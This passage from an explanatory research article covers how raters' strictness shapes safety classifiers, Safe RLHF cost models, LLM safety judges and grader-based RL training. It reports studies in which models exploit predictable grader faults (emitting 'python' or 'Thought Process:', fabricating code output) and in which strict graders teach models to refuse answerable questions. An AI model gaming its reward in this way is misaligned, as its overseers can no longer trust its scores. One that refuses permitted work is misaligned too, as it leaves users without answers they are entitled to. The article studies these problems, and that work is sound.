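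Individual adjustments like Raj's keep some of each person's standard, but they disadvantage unusual raters. Moving people towards the average improved predictions for 71.9% of them and worsened predictions for 28.1%. This affects people with few ratings most, and Raj recommends a separate check if those people come mainly from underrepresented groups.

One compromise is to correct raters' errors but keep their differing standards. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) removed raters whose labels were poor and described the remaining differences in severity as differences in "perspective". Telling errors from standards is difficult, but Mishra and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of rating helps. When trained raters apply written guidelines, departing from them is an error, even if it reflects sincere values. When a developer asks the public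 how harmful something seems, a strict answer is as valid as a lenient one, and only carelessness or misunderstanding needs correcting.

In both cases, developers need each rater's separate verdicts, because a majority label doesn't show how the raters differed. Repeating some items to check for carelessness costs little compared with collecting the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

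## What does a safety classifier inherit from its labels, and can the cut-off be moved later?

A safety classifier inherits the strictness of its labels, including strictness that nobody chose. Developers can move the cut-off on its scores later, but this works only if the scores rank cases by severity on both sides of the old cut-off. A classifier trained on labels that record only "safe" or "unsafe" often doesn't learn that ranking.

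### Asking about facts or about rules

Raters' strictness depends partly on what the developer asks them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for four settings: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of raters never saw the rule and only marked which features were present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a rater marked any of them. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group rated every item.

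The two methods should logically give the same answer, but asking about features produced more violation labels in all four settings. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Raters also reported 11 individual features more often when they had not seen the rule. Telling raters the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap.

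Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a false accusation when their answer is a judgment on somebody, so they give that person the benefit of the doubt in close cases. In signal detection terms, people raise their criterion when they judge somebody.

Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. When tested against raters' direct judgments of whether the rule was broken, the models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching to the direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

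A developer who wants a cautious monitor may prefer the harsher labels, but the wording of a question would then set the cut-off by accident. Because the gap varied so much between settings, no single change to the cut-off would correct this in every setting.

### How labels set the zero point of a cost model

The reward models used in RLHF usually learn from comparisons, which a uniform shift in strictness does not affect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A harsh rater and a generous one therefore train the same reward model if they rank replies identically.

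A safety limit needs more than a ranking, because it has to specify how much harm is too much. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two separate models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Raters compared pairs of replies for harmfulness and also labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The cost model, C, learns by minimizing

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l))

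averaged over all pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, y_w is the more harmful reply of the pair and y_l the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a reply labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the ordinary comparison. The other two push unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below it. A reply with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if its label is "unsafe" and 2.13 if its label is "safe".

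Suppose four replies have severities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two panels of raters agree on that order. The lenient panel labels only the worst reply unsafe, while the strict panel labels all but the mildest unsafe. The comparisons are identical, but the labels put the zero point in different places. In the simplest case, with costs one unit apart, the results are:

| Severity | Cost from lenient labels | Cost from strict labels |
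|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | −1 | 1 |

Dai and colleagues then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible, subject to

average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a constant that the developer chooses. With d at zero, a chatbot that gives all four replies equally often meets the limit under the lenient labels and breaks it under the strict ones. While the limit is broken, the training procedure keeps increasing the weight on cost relative to helpfulness, so stricter labels make the chatbot sacrifice more helpfulness. The developer could cancel the difference by setting d to −2 for the strict panel, but only if they knew how far apart the panels were.

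*Safe RLHF* used a strict labeling rule, under which a reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. If raters mistakenly saw a risk in 2% of harmless replies in each category, and these mistakes were independent across categories, they would label about a quarter of harmless replies unsafe.

Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful replies on the test prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%, as judged by the project's own crowdworkers. The comparisons contributed to this, since the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues instead used the raw scores of an ordinary safety classifier as the measure of harm.

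The labels do not always fix the zero point exactly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a reply labeled safe is repeatedly compared with an even safer one whose cost is fixed at −0.9. With five replies per prompt, there are two comparisons for every label, and the comparisons push the first reply's cost up to about 0.1, on the unsafe side. The example depends on the safer reply's cost being fixed. If the model could lower that cost too, it could satisfy the comparisons without moving the first reply above zero.

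Whether a system meets a limit on average cost also depends on how far apart the costs are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that two sets of costs can have the same ranking but different averages, so one can meet a safety limit that the other breaks. Comparison-based models tend to infer symmetrical cost distributions, but real costs often include a few extreme values. Underestimating these could make a dangerous system appear to meet the limit.

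### A label for disputed cases

Giving borderline cases their own label makes a classifier's strictness adjustable. Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. It treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), few existing examples were labeled "controversial", so the team had to create those labels. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Each pair of models then labeled the half it wasn't trained on, and the team marked a text as controversial when the two models disagreed.

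The team first write that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but later write that the strict model was the one with extra safe examples. The second statement is probably a slip, because extra safe examples lower the base rate of harm and, with it, every estimated probability of harm.

The same arithmetic shows which text gets labelled "controversial". Suppose the permissive model is trained on two safe examples for every unsafe one, the strict model is trained on the reverse, and each flags anything it rates as more than 50% likely to be harmful. Compared with a model trained on equal numbers, the permissive model halves the odds of harm and the strict one doubles them. Only the strict model therefore flags text to which the balanced model would give a probability of harm between one third and two thirds. The label marks this uncertainty and not necessarily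 moderate severity, because the text may also be very harmful or quite harmless but hard to classify.

The best mode depends on the benchmark. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the largest Qwen3Guard model on five sets of user prompts.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
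| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The Qwen team attribute this to the benchmarks' different safety policies. The labels in Aegis are stricter than those in OpenAI Moderation. Policies differ more over prompts than over responses, perhaps because some developers block a doubtful request at once and others wait to see whether the chatbot answers it safely.

The model's headline average over seven prompt benchmarks is 90.0, but this uses the better-scoring mode for each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard. An operator can get the higher figure only by knowing in advance which policy applies.

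Much of the information needed for the looser policy was already in the model's scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 safety classifiers on the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases across all cut-offs. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model reached 89.8, the second-highest result, but its F1 at the standard cut-off of 50% was only 68.9. The researchers' own classifier ranked the cases less well, at 84.5, yet had an F1 of 77.6. Qwen3Guard ranked these prompts well, but its cut-off was wrong for this benchmark.

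The Qwen team tested the controversial label in a smaller version of the model, where adding it raised the better mode's F1 on ToxicChat from 71.1 to 80.9. The comparison was with a two-label model at its default cut-off, so the result does not show how much of the gain could have come from moving that cut-off instead.

### Testing three standards on the same cases

*FlexGuard* introduces FlexBench, a benchmark that tests whether a classifier can adapt to a change in strictness. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses, each in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Each set has 1,000 benign cases and 250 in each other tier. The strict standard accepts only benign cases, the moderate standard also accepts low severity, and the loose standard accepts benign, low and moderate cases. A language model proposed a tier for each case, and human annotators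 checked and corrected these labels in two rounds.

The researchers retuned the cut-offs of existing classifiers for each standard, using 400 separate cases. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose standard (67.1) than under the strict one (83.0). The researchers conclude that adjusting the cut-off of a two-label classifier does not make it reliable when the standard changes.

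Part of that drop occurs because F1 usually falls as unsafe cases become rarer, and they make up 50% of the benchmark under the strict standard, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. The bell-curve model of signal detection gives a rough estimate of this effect. A classifier with a d′ of 1.88 can reach an F1 of 83 under the strict standard. If its d′ stays the same and its cut-off is chosen to maximize F1 under each standard, its F1 falls to 78 under the moderate standard and 72 under the loose one. The table compares these predictions with the actual results, and does the same for FlexGuard, the researchers' own classifier, starting from a d′ of 1.96.

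| Standard | Unsafe cases | Qwen3Guard, same skill | Qwen3Guard, actual | FlexGuard, same skill | FlexGuard, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 83 | 83.0 | 84 | 84.0 |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 78 | 75.2 | 79 | 83.1 |
| Loose | 25% | 72 | 67.1 | 73 | 78.3 |

On this estimate, the changing share of unsafe cases explains about 11 of the 16 points Qwen3Guard lost. It seems to have lost the other five because it is worse at separating high severity from moderate than low severity from benign. FlexGuard's score fell less than estimated, so it separated safe from unsafe cases better under the loose standard than under the strict one. The exact split depends on the assumption of bell curves, but any classifier with constant skill would probably lose some points.

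Comparing F1 scores exaggerates Qwen3Guard's weakness on prompts under the loose standard but understates its weakness on responses under the strict one. On responses, it scored 69.2 under the strict standard, 81.2 under the moderate one and 79.5 under the loose one. The strict standard has the most unsafe cases, which should raise F1, yet the score was barely above the 66.7 that flagging everything would achieve. Qwen3Guard could hardly distinguish mildly harmful responses from benign ones.

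Retuning the cut-off also made some scores worse. WildGuard, another open classifier, scored 77.5 on responses under the moderate standard with its cut-off unchanged, but 54.55 after retuning, exactly the score for flagging everything. The benchmark's figures for retuned classifiers are therefore not always the best those classifiers can do.

### Training on a scale of severity

FlexGuard writes out its reasoning about each text, then gives the text a category of harm and a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator can use the scoring guide's suggested cut-offs of 20 for the strict standard, 40 for the moderate and 60 for the loose, or tune the cut-off on a small set of labeled cases.

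The training data came from two public datasets labeled only safe or unsafe. The researchers had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each text against a written guide to severity. To keep these scores consistent with the original labels, they compressed them into separate ranges:

- for a text labeled safe, new score = 0.4 × the model's score;
- for a text labeled unsafe, new score = 40 + 0.6 × the model's score.

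A text that the language model scored at 70 therefore gets 28 if the original label was "safe" and 82 if it was "unsafe". This adjustment brought the scores closer to human ratings, raising agreement on the severity tier from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for responses. But FlexGuard still inherits the strictness of the original raters. Their labels determine whether a text's training score falls below or above 40, so a text they accepted can never have a training score that would fail the moderate standard.

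FlexGuard first learned to imitate the reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of

±1 for the category + 2 − 4 × (error in the score) / (largest possible error)

If the target is 80, the largest possible error is 80. A guess of 60 earns 1 point for the score, and a guess of 0 earns −2. A pass-or-fail reward with a cut-off of 40 would give guesses of 45 and 80 the same reward.

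With tuned cut-offs, FlexGuard averaged an F1 of 81.8 on prompts across the three standards, compared with 75.1 for Qwen3Guard. Its reward for accurate scores made a large difference, since a version rewarded only for choosing the right category averaged 69.7.

FlexGuard had an advantage in this test, though, because its training scores and the benchmark's labels were based on the same severity guide. On public benchmarks with ordinary safe/unsafe labels, it lost most of its lead. It averaged 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode and slightly below the 84.4 of a third classifier, BingoGuard. On responses it averaged 88.3, compared with 87.6 for Qwen3Guard. The severity scale therefore helps most clearly when the operator wants a different standard from the one in the original labels.

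### Why raters with different thresholds help

Safe/unsafe labels can also teach a scale of severity if the raters differ in strictness. Suppose each rater flags any text whose severity, *x*, reaches their personal threshold, *T*, and thresholds vary between raters with distribution *G*. The share of raters who flag the text is then

P(T ≤ x) = G(x)

which rises with severity. A classifier trained with the usual log loss learns to predict the average label. If it predicts *q* for a text that a share G of raters would flag, its expected loss is

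−G log q − (1 − G) log(1 − q)

and this is smallest when q = G. The classifier's score therefore rises with severity, and a developer can obtain any threshold *t* within the raters' range by flagging texts that score G(t) or more.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and raters' thresholds are spread evenly between 20 and 80. Half the raters flag a text of severity 50, and a quarter flag one of severity 35. A developer who wants a threshold of 35 can set the cut-off at 25% of raters. If every rater's threshold were 50, texts of severity 10 and 35 would both have an average label of zero, and the developer could not tell from the labels which is worse.

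A rater's random errors help similarly, but over a narrower range. If the threshold is 50 and the rater's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the rater flags a text of severity 40 about 2% of the time and a text of severity 30 almost never. The labels therefore contain some information about severity near the threshold and almost none further away. That may be why developers can often move a two-label classifier's cut-off, but only a little.

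A comparison in *FlexGuard* fits this account. It includes a version trained on random scores, drawn from a range centered on 20 for texts labeled safe and on 80 for those labeled unsafe. The scores varied, but their average depended only on the label. This version averaged 64.6 on prompts, almost the same as the 64.3 for a version trained on plain safe/unsafe labels. A version trained on scores from the language model, which reflected severity, averaged 77.9.

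Mixed thresholds have limits:

- **Range.** In the example, everyone passes a text below 20 and everyone flags one above 80, so the labels cannot rank texts beyond those points.
- **Sample size.** Near the middle, two texts five points apart in severity differ by only 8 percentage points in how many raters flag them. With 36 raters per text, the standard error of each average is also about 8 points. A classifier can reduce this problem by pooling labels from similar texts.
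- **Different values.** Raters must broadly agree on which texts are worse. If 30% of raters object to any mention of drugs, a harmless question about painkillers gets the same average label as a moderately threatening message.

Developers often take a majority vote before training, which discards the information in the raters' separate verdicts. The vote turns the gradual rise of G(x) into a step at the median rater's threshold, so the classifier learns much the same thing as it would from a single rater. Balagopalan and colleagues note that many large datasets have only a handful of labels per item. Developers who expect their standards to change could keep the separate verdicts and train on them, even if they test against the majority verdict.

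### Scores with no room to adjust

A classifier may learn about severity without its scores reflecting it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a classifier for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In 99.8% of cases, the probability it gave to "harmful" was practically 0 or 1. Moving the cut-off from 50% to 30% or 70% would therefore change almost none of its verdicts. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the classifier kept about a tenth of its recall.

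Na's own classifier gives a probability directly, without written reasoning. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced the gap to 1.5. Its scores were spread widely enough for an operator to adjust the cut-off. A classifier that reasons first can also allow this adjustment. FlexGuard does so by writing its score as a number from 0 to 100 after reasoning, rather than using the probability of a single word.

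A cut-off that works on one set of cases may also fail on another. *UniGuard* (2026) set a classifier's confidence cut-off so that it would decide 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three new benchmarks, a version without special training to make its confidence reliable decided only 34% to 42% of cases. It might still have looked accurate, because it was deciding only the easiest cases.

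### Changing the instructions of a language-model judge

When the overseer is a general-purpose language model, a developer can change its standard by rewriting its instructions, without new labels or training. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on records of AI agents at work. Five models judged 200 records each under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Both rubrics covered the same risks, but the strict one prohibited any violation, while the lenient one prohibited only clear and significant violations.

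| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Of the 516 changes, 515 went in the expected direction, so the judges clearly respond to strictness, but the size of the response varies widely between them. An operator who switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to DeepSeek-V3.2 would get a very different adjustment from the same edit to the wording.

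These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Weng and colleagues chose a sample in which existing strict and lenient human labels differed on half the records, compared with about a tenth of the whole benchmark. If the 200 records had the same mix, a judge that matched both sets of human labels perfectly would change about half its verdicts. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few, although the human raters had not used these rubrics.

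A classifier's verdicts can also shift in the right direction when the standard changes and still be inaccurate. On the FlexBench prompts, GPT-5 received separate instructions for each standard and scored 71.0 under the strict one, 77.6 under the moderate one and 71.3 under the loose one. The strict standard has the most unsafe cases, so it should have given the highest score if GPT-5 had followed all three equally well. Similarly, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing image classifiers often recognize risky content without reliably following a change in the rules about it.

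Weng and colleagues also rewrote the rubric without changing its meaning, and three people checked that each new version was equivalent, but some verdicts still changed. To account for randomness, the researchers subtracted the rate at which a judge changed its verdict when given the same instructions again. After this correction, moving the exceptions to the start of the rubric changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and rearranging the sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five judges, showed no extra changes.

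Loosening the rubric changed at least 32% of the judges' verdicts, while rewording it without changing its meaning changed at most about 10%. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless edits as to real changes in strictness. But an unintended shift of even a few percent matters if a developer is comparing two AI systems with similar safety records.

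When the researchers added irrelevant details to the judges' rubric, in the form of version numbers and notes about review committees, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. A developer who updates such details could therefore raise the measured rate of violations without changing the policy or the system under test. Judging the same records with the old and new rubrics would reveal the shift before anyone used the new verdicts as training labels.

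## Does a grader do more harm in training by passing bad work or failing good work?

Passing bad work does more harm when the model can discover what makes bad work pass. Failing good work usually only slows learning, but it can teach a model to stop attempting whole kinds of questions if declining to answer is safe. When the errors are random, neither kind is clearly worse.

Developers use a grader's verdicts to train monitors, and also to train models directly by rewarding a model when the grader passes its work. Relative to a fixed standard, a lenient grader passes some bad work (false positives) and a strict one fails some good work (false negatives). A "positive" here is a pass. In signal detection terms, where the positive verdict was a flag, passing bad work was a miss. Nearly all the experiments concern correctness in mathematics, code and factual questions, so applying their results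 to safety verdicts is an inference.

### One update with eight answers

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. The grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the method calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct:

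| Verdicts | First correct answer | Second correct answer | One wrong answer | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accurate | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Second correct answer fails | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| One wrong answer passes | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Failing one of the two correct answers discourages it but strengthens the push towards the other, while passing a wrong answer encourages it as much as the correct ones.

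The difference between passing bad work and failing good work is greater on hard questions. If only one of the eight answers is correct and the grader fails it, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. If none is correct and the grader passes one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

### What Youden's index predicts

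Youden's index, J, combines the two error rates:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that guesses has a J of 0, and a grader that is more likely to pass bad work than good work has a negative J. Unlike d′, J changes with strictness. The strict and lenient overseers from the introduction to signal detection both have a J of 0.43, while the equally skilled overseer of middling strictness has a J of 0.55.

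Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects learning. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are bad, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the simplest case, with small updates,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad answers rises or falls. If J is positive, bad answers eventually disappear. If J is zero, their share doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, they eventually replace the good ones. Random errors that leave J positive therefore change how fast the model learns but not the final result.

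The proof assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly and that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. It also leaves out the penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its original behavior. With that penalty, the model's accuracy levels off below 100%, at a point that depends on J, so noisy verdicts can lower it permanently.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts. They averaged five runs for each setting:

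| Good work failed | Bad work passed | J | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would have caught up.

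The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that passing bad work does more harm, and σ may explain why. When the model is right 13% of the time, the strict grader passes only 4% of answers and the lenient one 74%, which gives σ values of 0.19 and 0.44. The equation predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast under the strict grader. With groups of only eight, the strict grader's advantage is closer to 1.25 times, because 73% of its groups contain no passing answers.

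Once the model is right more than half the time, the equation favors the lenient grader instead. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training predicts faster progress when the grader never fails good work. They cite this analysis as support for the view that false negatives are easier to tolerate, but it supports the opposite view.

### Random errors do not settle the question

Other experiments with random errors have given conflicting results about which kind is worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model's score on six benchmarks, averaged over three runs, fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when the grader failed 10% of good work, and to 46.8 when it passed 10% of bad work. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used error rates of 50% on arithmetic problems. Passing bad work was slightly worse for Qwen3-1.7B, but failing good work was clearly worse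 for OLMo3-7B, with a final score of 80.0% compared with 87.4%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried 25 combinations of the two error rates on simple Python problems, and they warn that the results establish no general preference for strict or lenient graders. The best score during training was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, 0.878 with those rates swapped, and 0.781 with both at 50%. Strict grading gave the slightly higher score in the first pair, but lenient grading gave the higher score in another, with 0.886 for 15% false negatives and 50% false positives and 0.860 for those rates swapped. Each setting used the same single random seed.

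More runs of this experiment would not have shown which kind of error does more harm, because Plesner and colleagues applied each kind to a whole group of answers at once. A false-negative event turned every passed test in the group into a failure, and a false-positive event turned every failed test into a pass. If only one event occurred, all the answers scored the same and the model learned nothing about which was correct. If both occurred, the ranking reversed. When one kind of error has a rate of 50% and the other 5%, the ranking survives 47.5% of the time, disappears 50% of the time and reverses 2.5% of the time, regardless of which kind has the higher rate.

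The score of 0.781 is also surprisingly high for a model trained with a grader whose J is zero, since the model scored only 0.487 before training. The reward penalized answers without a properly marked block of code, and the noise did not affect that penalty, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

The same researchers' main experiment reversed all the verdicts in a randomly chosen share of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score under accurate grading. Reversing 10% of answers individually did more damage than reversing 10% of groups. A reversed group misleads the model consistently, and the much larger number of accurate groups cancels it out, but individual errors disrupt the ranking within many groups.

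### Errors the model can find and repeat

Real graders rarely err at random. Egashira and colleagues built graders with predictable faults and trained two models to add and subtract long decimals. The table gives the share of new problems that each model then solved:

| Grader's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
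| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The grader that tolerates a 10% error most resembles an overseer with a lenient acceptance threshold. Models trained with it learned to get roughly the right answer and then stopped improving. By about the 50th update, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost all the rewards were equal. Leniency can therefore leave a model with little information to learn from, just as strictness can.

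The effect of a keyword depended on what the models wrote along with it. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly continued with sound arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and made up its output. The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to the models. When the grader tolerated errors on only one side of the correct answer, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse.

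Models can also learn to avoid a predictable false negative. When the grader failed every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still improved at arithmetic, though a developer might not want a model that answers in Chinese.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same pattern across 58 studies. False positives that a model could learn to trigger led to stalled or collapsing performance, while random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, a language-model judge tended to pass answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Some false positives do little harm because the model never learns to produce them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 8.8% of the programs that earned a reward passed weak tests but failed stronger ones. These programs raised the training reward,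 but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, but they rely on a single comparison by Rad and colleagues and are more cautious about the evidence as a whole. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from a single run. Other models may tolerate grading errors less well. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30% of its verdicts, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

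### When the model can decline to answer

A strict grader can do lasting harm if the model has a safe alternative to answering. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a language-model judge passed it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The average reward for answering is therefore

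false-positive rate + J × chance of being right

and answering pays only if this exceeds 0.5. With a perfect judge, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The researchers varied the judge's strictness by changing how confident it had to be before passing an answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the break-even point calculated from the judge's average error rates.

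| Answers the judge passes | Good failed | Bad passed | J | Answering pays above | Says "I don't know" | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 49% | 0.38 | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 64% | 26% | 18% | 0.56 | 57% | 26% | 42% |
| 49% | 42% | 6% | 0.52 | 85% | 48% | 88% |
| 37% | 56% | 2% | 0.42 | Never | 61% | 98% |

The most lenient and the strictest judges had a similar J but taught opposite habits. Under the most lenient judge, almost any guess was worth making, and the model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained with an answer key. Under the strictest judge, declining earned a higher reward on average than answering, even when the model was certain.

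The last column counts the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, that the model got right before training. The judge's confidence in these answers was slightly lower, so a strict threshold failed most of them. The model then refused nearly all such questions, including ones it had not been trained on, but still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the answers.

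Very few verdicts caused this. Of the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered only twelve about former states. In an artificial grader about as strict as an answer key, changing those twelve verdicts from pass to fail raised the share of capitals the model refused to name from 5% to 90%.

Across all questions, strictness lowered Llama's score from 82 under the most lenient judge to 69 under the strictest, on a scale where a correct answer earns 100 and "I don't know" earns 50. A Qwen model did best under a judge that passed about half its answers.

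This experiment is probably the most relevant to safety training, because a chatbot's refusal will usually pass a check for harmful content. A strict safety grader might therefore teach a chatbot to refuse whole categories of harmless requests. Yue and Vance could not test this, because the judges' rejections in the one refusal task they tried were not concentrated in particular categories.

The effect of overly strict warnings may also depend on how obvious the danger is. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a language-model agent that works out safety rules from danger warnings, without reinforcement learning. In two simple simulated environments, false warnings at rates of up to 50% did no harm. In a third, where the agent had to behave the same whether or not a supervisor was present, its score fell from 41 to 17 once the rate reached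 20%.

### Choosing which error to risk

Failing good work is the safer error when bad work can pass because of something the model can copy, such as a phrase, a format or an almost correct answer. But enough good work must still pass, because the model learns from a group of answers only if their verdicts differ. If a model solves 5% of the problems it attempts, an accurate grader gives mixed verdicts in 34% of groups of eight. That falls to 18% if the grader fails half of all good work, and to 4% if it fails nine-tenths of it.

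A grader that passes fewer answers than are right must fail some right ones, however skilled it is. Yue and Vance point out that if a share *A* of answers passes and a share *R* is right, the grader must fail at least 1 − A/R of the right answers. With 83% right and 35% passing, that minimum is 58%. As the model improves, the minimum rises unless the grader also passes more answers. Before training, a developer can check which kinds of good work the grader fails most often, since a model that is allowed to decline tasks is likely to stop attempting those first.

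Developers can also use more than one grader during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with an accurate one for one update in ten, and models that had stopped improving then did nearly as well as models graded accurately throughout. The fault that had caused a complete collapse required the accurate grader at every second update. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead recommends trusting a lenient grader's failing verdicts but treating its passes as unconfirmed. How much a model can learn from the failing verdicts depends on how many wrong answers the grader catches. The public tests for programming problems caught 82–91% of them, while a language model checking its own mathematics caught only 9–13%.

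## How strict should an overseer be when its attention is limited?

An overseer should interrupt an agent when the expected harm from letting an action pass is greater than the expected loss from stopping it. A tired or distracted person prevents less harm with each interruption, so fewer interruptions are worthwhile.

### Labeling and interrupting are separate choices

How probable a failure must be before a monitor interrupts the agent depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with an unnecessary interruption. The acceptance threshold used to produce the monitor's labels does not determine this probability.

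Let *p* be the probability that an action is a failure. Interrupting wastes c_FA if the action was fine, and letting it pass costs c_miss if it was a failure. Interrupting is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_miss

which rearranges to

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a study of approval systems for coding agents, Turan (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless interruption, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should have been blocked. Suppose a wrong edit to a settings file has a penalty of 5 because someone can undo it, and wrongly deleting a database with no backup has a penalty of 50. The monitor should then interrupt edits when the chance of failure is above 17% and deletions when it is above 2%. If both actions have a 5% chance of failure, the average penalty for interrupting either one is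 0.95. The average penalty for letting the action through is 0.25 for the edit and 2.5 for the deletion, so the monitor should allow the edit and stop the deletion.

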